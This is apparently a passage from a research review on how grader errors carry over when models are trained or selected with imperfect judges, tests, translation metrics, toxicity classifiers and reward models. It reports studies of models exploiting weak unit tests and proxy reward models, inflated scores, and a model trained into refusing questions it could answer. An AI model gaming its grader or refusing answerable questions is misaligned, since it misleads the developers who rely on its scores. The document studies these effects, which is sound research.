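A grader's error can also be consistent without giving the model a general pattern to learn. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied weak unit tests that accept the same wrong program whenever it appears. Zhang used reinforcement learning to train small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on 250 short programming tasks. Zhang rewarded one version using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred automatically generated tests per task.

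The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out tasks, which Zhang scored with the larger set of tests, the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart. The share of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Because the error stayed about constant, a developer who reported the weak tests' pass rate would have overstated the model's ability but got its improvement roughly right. The runs lasted only 400 steps, so they don't rule out that larger models, or models trained for longer, would learn to exploit the weak tests.

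### What 814 training runs carried over to new questions

The most detailed evidence on which of the grader's errors the trained model learns comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026). In 814 reinforcement-learning runs, Yue and Vance trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the model on about 750 others.

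The graders included an answer key, five LLM judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and artificial graders whose errors Yue and Vance placed by hand. The small judges gave each answer a probability of being correct. At the default threshold of 0.5, they accepted many wrong answers, and the models trained with these judges rarely learned to abstain. So Yue and Vance also tried stricter thresholds, the strictest of which accepted about 35% of the untrained model's answers.

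When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model usually memorised it for that question alone. On training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. The result was even clearer with an artificial grader that used a hash function to accept an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, so that there was no pattern to learn. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, the same as chance.

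Memorisation depended on the model seeing a question more than once. The first repeat raised the share of wrong training answers that the judge accepted by 12 percentage points, and by the fifth time the model saw a question, the rise was 24 to 28 points. Extra training steps without extra repeats made almost no difference.

The graders' correct verdicts about single answers carried over no better. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with the untrained model under a rule that samples 32 answers to each question and abstains where they agree least. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points out of 100 below that rule on average, and models trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. For factual recall, quality does not carry over in full, contrary to the simple model's assumption. Skills such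 as arithmetic may well carry over better.

Errors that followed a visible pattern were another matter. Yue and Vance measured each error's effect on new questions as a share of its effect on training questions:

| Grader's error | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts wrong answers, counting errors it shares with other judges | 26% |
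| Strict judge rejects right answers | 17–27% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

A grader's preference for a certain form of answer carries over to the trained model because the model can apply that form to any question. In all eight runs with a grader that favored long answers, the trained model gave longer answers to new questions. Learning the grader's preferred form can even improve accuracy. After training with OLMo as the grader, Llama answered one set of questions in full sentences and correctly answered about a third of those it used to get wrong.

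The lasting harm from the grader's errors depended on whether the model could recognise the pattern in them from the question or the answer. The table might suggest that wrongly rejecting answers does more lasting harm than wrongly accepting them, but a direct test did not support this.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Yue and Vance tested Llama on 270 capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. None of these capitals had appeared in training. Llama answered 187 correctly before training. After training with the Qwen3.5 judge at its strictest threshold, it said "I don't know" to 98% of those 187, but to only 1% of the present-day capitals it had answered correctly.

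Llama had correctly answered only 12 of the training set's questions about capitals of former states, and the judge had rejected 11 of those answers. They fell below its threshold of a 0.98 probability of being correct, though it did not rate them as likely to be wrong. For example, it gave "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a probability of 0.96.

To test whether so few verdicts could be responsible, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its verdicts at a looser threshold, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the twelve verdicts. With all twelve set to accept, Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it had answered correctly before training. With all twelve set to reject, it refused 90%. Each figure is the average of three runs, and Llama refused far more in every run with the twelve set to reject than in any run with them set to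 accept. At the strictest threshold, setting just four of the twelve to reject made Llama refuse 85%.

Llama also treated former-state and present-day capitals more differently than the judges used to train it did. At the strictest threshold, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. The Llama models trained with this judge refused 89% and 5%, respectively. Across the judges, Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Qwen showed the same pattern less strongly, refusing 31–58% of them. A judge's error rate on a type of question is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the trained model will show the error.

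The models could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

Ordinary monitoring would have missed all of this. The strict judges' models refused 25.5 questions per 100 that they could have answered, compared with 26.6 for models trained with a grader that rejected right answers at random and produced the same overall abstention rate, but their refusals were concentrated on different kinds of questions. At the looser threshold, the Llama models trained with the Qwen3.5 judge scored 81 out of 100 on true reward, compared with 82 at the default threshold, and gave a third as many wrong answers. A developer would probably have preferred them, even though they refused 42% of the questions about former-state capitals.

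The judge's own score would have shown the loss in quality as an improvement. A right answer that the judge rejects receives 0 when it should receive 1. If the model learns to say "I don't know" instead, that response correctly receives 0.5. The score has risen by 0.5 while quality has fallen by 0.5, so the inflation is one point. A grader can therefore inflate a score by underrating good answers as well as by overrating bad ones.

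A majority vote of the five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Yue and Vance got better results with a much simpler grader. They sampled 32 answers from each model before training, then rewarded the model for giving the answer that at least 20 of those samples agreed on, and for abstaining when no answer reached 20. On average this came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, and the models refused only 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals. It worked less well for Qwen on one dataset, where the untrained model was overconfident and needed a stricter cut-off.

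These results are limited because most conditions had between two and six runs, and both of the lost categories that Yue and Vance identified (the other was questions of the form "In what country is X?") came from one dataset. A penalty also kept the models close to their untrained versions. In two Llama runs without it, training with a lenient judge halved accuracy on new questions, so training does not always preserve knowledge as well as the capitals example suggests.

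### From reinforcement learning to filtered fine-tuning

Yue and Vance used reinforcement learning with accept-or-reject rewards. In reinforcement learning, rejecting an answer makes the model less likely to give it again, whereas a filter only leaves the answer out of the training data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes filtered fine-tuning as reward-weighted training with the negative examples removed.

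In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to introductory programming problems, keeping the number of training examples constant. Withholding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points.

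They then tried the same two errors in reinforcement learning, each at 25%. Marking correct programs as wrong now clearly harmed the model, because training pushed it away from solutions that worked. Its attempts during training passed 60.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% when the grader made no errors. The results on new problems differed in the same direction but were too noisy to show which error was worse.

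The finding that isolated wrong answers mostly affect only their own questions should also hold for filtered fine-tuning. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added 1,300 programs to the model's training data, each of which failed at least one test. Accuracy on new problems fell by only 0.10 points, whereas adding 1,300 correct programs raised it by 5.15. When they mixed the two kinds, accuracy rose in proportion to the share of correct programs, so the wrong ones seem mainly to have taken the place of correct ones. Nobody had selected the wrong programs for a shared feature, however, so these results provide little evidence about systematic errors.

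Research on training with mislabeled data supports the same conclusion. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reviews evidence that neural networks learn consistent patterns before they fit the noise in particular examples. How much a model memorises may depend on the training method. Yue and Vance used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites findings that such methods memorise fewer wrong labels than full fine-tuning. A model that is fully fine-tuned for many passes over the kept data is likely to memorise more errors, at least on the training prompts.

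There is also direct evidence that data selection can pass on a systematic preference without reinforcement learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) started with 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers. It scored each pair by how much a prompt describing a trait, such as sycophancy, increased a small model's preference for the answer labeled better. It then used these scores to select 25,000 pairs. Several models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the trait than models trained on a random subset. The training also used the worse answers, so it isn't quite filtered fine-tuning, but nobody wrote new text to teach the trait.

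Whether a filter could cause something like the lost capitals can so far only be inferred, and it probably depends on what the pipeline does with a question when the grader rejects every answer to it. If the pipeline drops the question, the model sees no examples of that type, and training is unlikely to change how it answers such questions. If the pipeline keeps the best-scoring output for every prompt, and "I don't know" outscores a rejected answer, the model will train on refusals to exactly that type of question.

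It is also uncertain whether a fine-tuned model would favor some answers more strongly than its grader does. Fine-tuning teaches a model to match the proportions in its training data, whereas reinforcement learning keeps making rewarded answers more likely for as long as the reward improves. But many developers have a model give its single most likely answer, as Yue and Vance did in their tests. If 60% of the kept examples for some type of question are refusals, a model that matches that proportion will refuse every time when it gives only its most likely answer.

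### Losses that the filtering grader cannot detect

A filter can also remove good answers without lowering the score that the same grader later gives the model. If the grader wrongly rejects good answers of a certain kind, a model that stops producing them will score no worse, and may score better. Inspecting the kept data won't reveal this error, because the rejected answers aren't in it.

Such rejections are common and rarely random. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because they differed from the answer key in language, formatting or notation. They also describe a grader without an answer key that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Filtering with that grader would remove about half of the correct solutions to hard problems, which are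 usually the most valuable to learn from. Zhou and colleagues' finding that withheld answers did almost no harm does not apply here, because they kept every problem in the training data.

A reference measure can also miss the effects of a grader's error. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned to answer in Chinese. The answers were still right, so a measure of mathematical correctness would not have revealed the problem, although the model had become much less useful to anyone who reads only English.

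Average scores can also hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained on the majority vote of their own answers. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, yet average accuracy on a single attempt held steady or rose. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with 1,300 wrong programs, single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts fell by 3.16 points.

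Yue and Vance suggest looking for these losses before training. A developer can take the answers that the untrained model gives most consistently, run the grader on them, and count the rejections by type of question. In their experiments about 90% of such answers were right, so if the grader rejects most of the answers to one type of question, the model may stop answering that type. The count needs no answer key, but it can find losses only in the types of question that someone thought to separate.

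## Filtering a fixed pool of data: translation, toxicity and web text

Many developers filter text that already exists, such as translations or web pages, instead of the model's own answers. They usually filter the pool only once, so the model can't move closer to what the grader scores highly with every round. The trained model writes new text, so any inflation in its scores should come mainly from the grader's systematic errors. Experiments in machine translation are mostly consistent with this, but they also show that the graders' scores are a poor guide to which filter is best.

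### Filtering translations

Translation researchers often use the same automatic metrics to filter training data, choose between outputs and report results. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. From a pool of 10 million translation pairs, they selected 80,000 at random and the 80,000 that each of three metrics, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, rated highest. They then trained Gemma-2B, a small general-purpose language model, on each of the four selections. The metrics are neural networks that can rate a translation without a human translation to compare it with. Their selections barely overlapped, so they seem to measure different things.

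The table gives the four models' scores on a standard English–Chinese test. BLEU and chrF are older metrics that count the words or characters a translation shares with a human reference translation.

| Training data | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 | 24.36 |
| Chosen by COMETKiwi | **72.99** | 73.23 | 2.59 | **26.16** | **26.57** |
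| Chosen by xCOMET | 68.54 | **74.75** | 3.30 | 24.16 | 26.13 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | **2.44** | 23.07 | 24.04 |

The model trained on the data a neural metric selected scores best on that metric, but its advantage is small compared with the total gain. Filtering with COMETKiwi raised the COMETKiwi score by 5.20 points, and filtering with MetricX raised the same score by 4.29, or 82% as much. On xCOMET and MetricX, the best rival filter achieved 82% and 90% of the gain from filtering with the metric itself.

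The remaining 10–18% is not an estimate of the inflation, because it leaves out any errors that the metrics share, and neural metrics tend to have similar architectures and training data. BLEU and chrF are more useful here because they have no learned biases. BLEU rose with all three filters and chrF with two. Pombal and colleagues used nine metrics, including versions of xCOMET and MetricX that do use a reference translation. The filtered model scored higher than the random one in 25 of the 27 comparisons. The exceptions were the xCOMET filter on BLEURT (another neural metric) and the MetricX filter on chrF. English–Chinese was also the language pair with the strongest distortions, and the COMETKiwi filter improved every metric on all four pairs in the study.

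So filtering very probably did improve the translations, but it's much harder to say which filter is best, because two ways of keeping a metric from scoring its own selection give different winners. One is to compare each pair of filters using the third metric, which selected neither set. MetricX comes out best that way, because xCOMET ranks it above COMETKiwi and COMETKiwi ranks it above xCOMET. The other is to use BLEU and chrF, which both rank COMETKiwi first and MetricX last.

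Neither a third neural metric nor BLEU and chrF can settle which of the three filters is best. The neural metric may share one filter's errors more than another's, while BLEU and chrF penalize good translations that use different words from the reference. Nobody rated these models' translations by hand, so a developer choosing between the filters would need to have people rate a sample.

Adding a reference translation doesn't make a metric independent of the filter either. The model trained on xCOMET's selection also scored best on the reference-based version of xCOMET, and the model trained on MetricX's selection scored best on the reference-based version of MetricX.

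### Letting a metric choose the output

Metrics can also select translations after training. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the model generates several candidate translations of a sentence. A metric compares each candidate with the others, and the system outputs the one that is most similar to the rest on average. This resembles best-of-n, except that each candidate's score depends on the other candidates.

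Pombal and colleagues tried this with 20 candidates from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized for translation. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model simply writes the most probable next word-piece each time. These are again English–Chinese scores:

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.34 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
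| Chosen by COMET | **88.38** | 72.55 | **1.17** | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | **74.33** | 1.18 | 39.14 | 38.91 |

Scores diverged much more when a metric was used in decoding than when it was used to filter training data. Choosing translations with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered BLEURT slightly and BLEU by 4.25 points. Choosing them with BLEURT raised BLEURT and lowered COMET. On the other three language pairs, decoding with a neural metric improved all the neural metric scores, but BLEU and chrF still fell.

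Choosing the best of 20 translations is weaker selection than keeping 80,000 pairs out of 10 million. In the normal model, keeping the top 0.8% raises the average score by 2.74 standard deviations, while taking the best of 20 raises it by 1.87. The difference between learnable and single-answer errors can explain why the weaker selection distorts the scores more. Most single-answer errors don't carry over through training, but with decoding the user receives the selected translation itself, along with any error that raised its score. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and a web-scale pool varies far more than 20 translations of one sentence, but the direction is what the simple model predicts.

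The distortion also makes the usual rules for interpreting a score less reliable. According to an earlier study that Pombal and colleagues cite, when one system leads another by more than one COMET point, people prefer the leading system more than 90% of the time. That figure came from systems that had not used COMET to choose their outputs, so it is likely to be too high for a system that did.

Scores for individual sentences show where the disagreement comes from. When Pombal and colleagues compared a larger Tower model with a smaller one, both decoding greedily, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared COMET-based decoding with greedy decoding, the metrics still agreed on about 63%, but the share of sentences where COMET rose and chrF fell grew to roughly a third. An average over the whole test set mixes these sentences with the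 majority, where the metrics agree.

LLM judges showed the same pattern. On Chinese–English translation, using Prometheus 2 to choose the output raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. A second LLM-based judge, InstructScore, also rated Prometheus's choices above the greedy translations. A developer who used one LLM judge to check the other would therefore have concluded that the translations had improved, despite the lower COMET score.

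*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports that people did not generally rate the output of single-metric decoding above greedy output, although neural metrics scored it higher. Earlier studies had found that people preferred such translations, so decoding with a metric is sometimes useful. But a higher score from a neural metric is not enough to show that the translations improved.

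Kovacs and colleagues found that human raters scored translations chosen by an ensemble of metrics higher than those from greedy decoding. Under the normal model, averaging several graders' scores reduces the error, which may explain this result. If four graders each have an error variance of 0.36 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their scores has an error variance of 0.225. Adding more graders of the same kind can't bring it below 0.18, because the shared error remains.

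A translation competition in 2024 gave similar evidence on a larger scale. A Tower system that used COMET for decoding came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but the human ratings did not support that result. Pombal and colleagues scored each metric from 0 to 1 on how well its comparisons between this system and its rivals matched the human ones. COMET, which had chosen the outputs, scored 0.828. COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scored between 0.820 and 0.822, and chrF scored 0.596. Replacing COMET with another neural metric would not have helped, and replacing it with chrF would have made the ranking much worse. Pombal and colleagues got slightly better rankings by using several other metrics to correct COMET's scores.

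### Filtering out toxic text

The clearest older example of one grader both filtering training data and scoring the trained model is *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). The study used Perspective API, a toxicity tool that Hartmann and colleagues found in both roles across the literature. Perspective gives each text a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that readers would find it toxic. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on C4, a large collection of web text. They filtered C4 by removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection, respectively.

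Each model then continued every prompt in a large set taken from the web 25 times. The main measure was how often at least one of the 25 continuations received a Perspective score above 0.5. On non-toxic prompts, this happened 44% of the time without filtering and 28%, 20% and 17% of the time with the three filters.

Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the outputs. The model generated up to four continuations, and the system returned the first one that a separate classifier, based on the language model BERT, scored below 0.01. If none qualified, it returned the one with the lowest score. Combined with the strictest training filter, this lowered the rate on non-toxic prompts to 1%.

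Human annotators also found that the models had become less toxic. At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per model version, and the average human ratings decreased broadly in line with Perspective's. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the strictest training filter reduced the average human toxicity rating from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African-American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 for a comparison group of tweets associated with white speakers. The standard errors were between 0.02 and 0.04.

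But Perspective's scores became less informative about individual continuations. The table shows the rank correlation between each classifier's scores and the human ratings:

| Version of the model | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
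| Training filter at 0.05, plus output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Output filter alone | 0.35 | 0.62 |

With 300 continuations per version, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. The drop from 0.49 to 0.38 with the mildest filter could therefore be chance, but the drop to 0.17 is too large for that.

The results for the training filters seem to support the idea that the grader used to select the data becomes less reliable than other graders. At the strictest setting, the correlation with human ratings had fallen by 0.19 for Perspective, which filtered the data, and by only 0.05 for the BERT classifier. A developer who wanted to know which outputs were still toxic would have done better with the BERT classifier.

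A grader's part in selecting the data can't be the only cause of these changes. When Welbl and colleagues used the output filter alone, the BERT classifier did the selecting, yet its correlation stayed about the same and Perspective's fell to 0.35. When they added a method that steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, on top of the strictest training filter and the output filter, Perspective's correlation rose back to 0.49.

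Agreement would fall somewhat even if the classifier's error rates never changed. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, about 9% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If filtering cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, false alarms rise to about 69% of the flagged texts. Welbl and colleagues found this kind of change after strong filtering, when annotators judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

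These false alarms make the filtered model look more toxic than it is, so Perspective understates the improvement. Perspective would inflate the improvement if it scored toxic text as harmless. The researchers drew about 70% of the rated continuations from those with Perspective scores below 0.5, so the fall in human ratings is some evidence that missed toxicity did not cancel out the gain. The study is a better example of a grader's scores becoming uninformative than of a grader reporting a false improvement. Once nearly all outputs score close to zero, a further drop may mean only that the model has stopped writing harmless text that the grader scores too high.

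Perspective's errors also followed a pattern. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear. Perspective also gave tweets in African-American English an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for the other group. It still rated the filtered model's continuations of those tweets as more toxic than its continuations of the other group's tweets, while human annotators found similar levels of toxicity in both.

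A filter with these errors removes harmless text by and about particular groups, and the toxicity score doesn't measure this loss. Welbl and colleagues found it by testing how well the models predicted different kinds of text. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. Filtering made its predictions worse for both, but more so for the women. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for the other tweets, and more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about any other ethnic group tested.

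The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text in general. The model trained on the remaining 22% of documents predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Annotators still rated the filtered models' continuations nearly as grammatical and comprehensible as before. Human evaluation can therefore confirm a filter's intended benefit and still miss this kind of decline.

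### Benchmarks as the second grader

Developers who filter web text for general quality rarely report the filter's score for the trained model. They report benchmark results instead. These are graded with an answer key, but they may not be independent of the filter, because a quality classifier and a benchmark can favor the same kind of text.

In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of open French–English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting benchmark questions in web text. They made 35 short documents, each containing a question and its solution. Fifteen came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, ten from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and ten from the graduate-level science test GPQA. They mixed these with 99,965 ordinary web documents and had four quality classifiers rank all 100,000.

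The DCLM classifier, which helped select the training data for the open model OLMo 2, placed every MMLU and GSM8K document in its top 5%. A developer who kept only that 5% would make any leaked question from these benchmarks about 20 times as common in the training data. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, also ranked benchmark documents high, though less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier did not rank them noticeably higher than other documents.

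The classifiers' training explains much of the difference. The DCLM classifier was trained to distinguish ordinary web text from two other sources: synthetic instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Those two sources contain many short questions with direct answers, which is also the format of a benchmark. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on ratings of educational value. The Gaperon classifier was trained on an LLM's ratings of qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, and the LLM's instructions did not reward the question-and-answer format.

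Filtering can raise a benchmark score in two ways. It can increase the share of leaked test questions in the training data, which is contamination, or the share of text that merely resembles them. Removing the leaked questions would fix only the first problem. Text that resembles the test questions gives the model more practice with exam-style questions, so its exam results may improve more than its other abilities.

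Godey and colleagues ranked the planted documents but did not train a model on them, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores would rise. Their other results suggest that a few leaked questions may not raise scores much. When they deliberately trained a nearly finished 8-billion-parameter model on benchmark test sets, the test sets had to make up about 16% of the training mix before the model matched Qwen-2-7B's average score. Leaks present from the start of training may have a larger effect, and Godey and colleagues cite other work in which early contamination led to complete memorization.

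The effect is also hard to detect from scores alone. Godey and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for the exact wording of MMLU questions and found 24% of them, compared with 1% in the data for its predecessor. OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the questions they found than on the rest. But other developers' models showed similar gaps: 5.4 points for Mistral-7B and 6.4 for EuroLLM-9B. These models may have been trained on the same web pages, or the questions may simply be easier. Some of the matches were accidental, because phrases like "Which of the following statements is true?" are common.

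The Gaperon models did rather badly on benchmarks. Godey and colleagues instead point to an LLM judge's ratings of the models' text, where the versions trained mainly on their filtered data tended to beat models of similar size in both languages. That comparison has a similar weakness, because the judge rated qualities such as coherence and grammar, which were also among the criteria for Gaperon's filter. Models do well on tests that reward what their training data was filtered for, whether that is exam-style text or clear prose, so neither result shows which filter selects better data in general.

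### What a quality classifier selects

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that the usual explanation for why such filters work is often wrong. According to that explanation, the filters find web pages that resemble a small set of trusted, high-quality documents. They trained classifiers to distinguish several such reference sets from ordinary web text, kept the highest-scoring fraction of the web documents, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Enough text always remained to train without repeating any, so the comparisons reflect the choice of data, not its quantity.

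As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the reference set itself. For most reference sets, the predictions improved at first and then got worse, though they should have kept improving if filtering brought the training data closer to the reference set. For two sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

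The reason lies in what the classifier calculates. An ideal classifier ranks a document by the ratio

r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the document's probabilities under the reference set and under ordinary web text. Suppose document A has a probability of 0.010 under both, and document B has 0.002 under the reference set and 0.0001 under web text. B is only a fifth as typical of the reference set as A, but its ratio is 20 and A's is 1, so the classifier ranks B far higher. A strict filter therefore selects documents that are unlike the rest of the web, even when they are not very typical of the reference set.

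Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth and got much worse at predicting the lowest. The highest-scoring tenth was also the most similar to ARC-Easy, which explains how benchmark accuracy could rise while the data moved away from the reference set as a whole.

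This departure from the reference set can be useful. In another experiment, the researchers used a classifier to collect a new reference set large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it reached 50.1% on ARC-Easy. They then used the new set as the reference for a second classifier. A model trained on the top 1% of web documents by that classifier's score reached 53.8%. A method designed to imitate the reference set gave better predictions of OpenOrca than the classifier did, but lower benchmark accuracy.

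So the filters did improve ARC-Easy results, and nothing in these experiments suggests that those gains were false. But the benchmark results can't confirm the broader claim that the filtered data is of higher quality. Nait Saada and colleagues tested one version of that claim, that training on better data should also make a model better at predicting worse data. It held when they lowered quality by scrambling the words in some documents, but not when the classifier defined the quality levels. They conclude that this kind of filtering is best seen as a way to align training data with the benchmarks.

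When ARC-Easy itself was the reference set, stricter filtering improved both the model's accuracy and its predictions of the reference set, and final accuracy was higher than with any other reference set tested. But ARC-Easy had both defined the filter and supplied the score. Even if no test question leaks into the training data, a developer who filters this way needs a different benchmark to find out whether the model has improved at anything besides ARC-Easy.

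## Stronger selection: best-of-n, repeated rounds and reinforcement learning

Developers who sample from their own model can select much more strongly than they could by filtering a fixed pool once, because they can draw more answers per prompt, repeat the cycle of sampling, filtering and training, or use reinforcement learning. In the normal model, stronger selection keeps raising both quality and score inflation, but with real graders, quality sometimes levels off or falls while the score keeps climbing.

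### A reward model in place of people

Measuring quality at many levels of selection pressure would take a huge number of human ratings, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They treated this "gold" model's score as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the labels. They then used each small model as the grader for a language model, through either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

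The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at zero. The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises with d, and β is how quickly the gains erode. The team fitted the best-of-n formula to results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted new results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

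Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best n is very sensitive to β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. If β doubles to 0.4, it peaks at d = 1.25, or about 12 samples. A value of n that was safe with one grader is therefore a poor guide to what is safe with another.

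Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. The small model's score rises roughly in proportion to d, but faster than α. The difference between the two slopes is the winner's curse from the normal model. They attribute most of β to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training, where its judgments become less reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may reward length well beyond the point where length helps. If a is the slope of the small model's score, then:

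inflation ≈ (a − α)d + βd²

The second term grows faster than the first, so a developer who checks the grader under mild selection will mostly see the effect of the first. The formula is approximate because the team found no satisfactory formula for the small models' own scores.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, but making the language model larger hardly changed the gap between the two scores or the divergence at which the gold score peaked. Adding a penalty on KL divergence didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence.

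Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method doesn't transfer to the other. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the small reward model. In that comparison, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between the small model's score and the gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

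The formula also gives a prediction for repeated rounds. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, so the total is:

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining the grader therefore adds βd log k. Retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the winner's curse. The paper derives this result without testing it, and assumes the coefficients stay the same from round to round. The benefit also depends on new labels, because k rounds with a fixed grader amount to one long run.

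The gold model is itself a reward model, and the small ones learned from its labels. If it overrates long answers, for instance, the small models will learn to do the same, and the resulting shift toward longer answers will register as an improvement. The measured gap therefore leaves out any error the gold model makes relative to human judgment.

### Expert iteration, from STaR to Llama 2

Expert iteration began as a training loop in which a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower "expert", and the improved apprentice then takes the expert's place. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to language models in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning for thousands of questions, then fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that led to the correct answer. The fine-tuned model wrote the next batch, and the cycle repeated until accuracy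 stopped improving. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model reached 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger.

The filter checked only the final answer against the answer key, so it could also keep bad reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guesses at random will be right a fifth of the time. When the model got a question wrong, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there, then trained on this reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. Accuracy on new questions is still a fair measure of the final answers, but it is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

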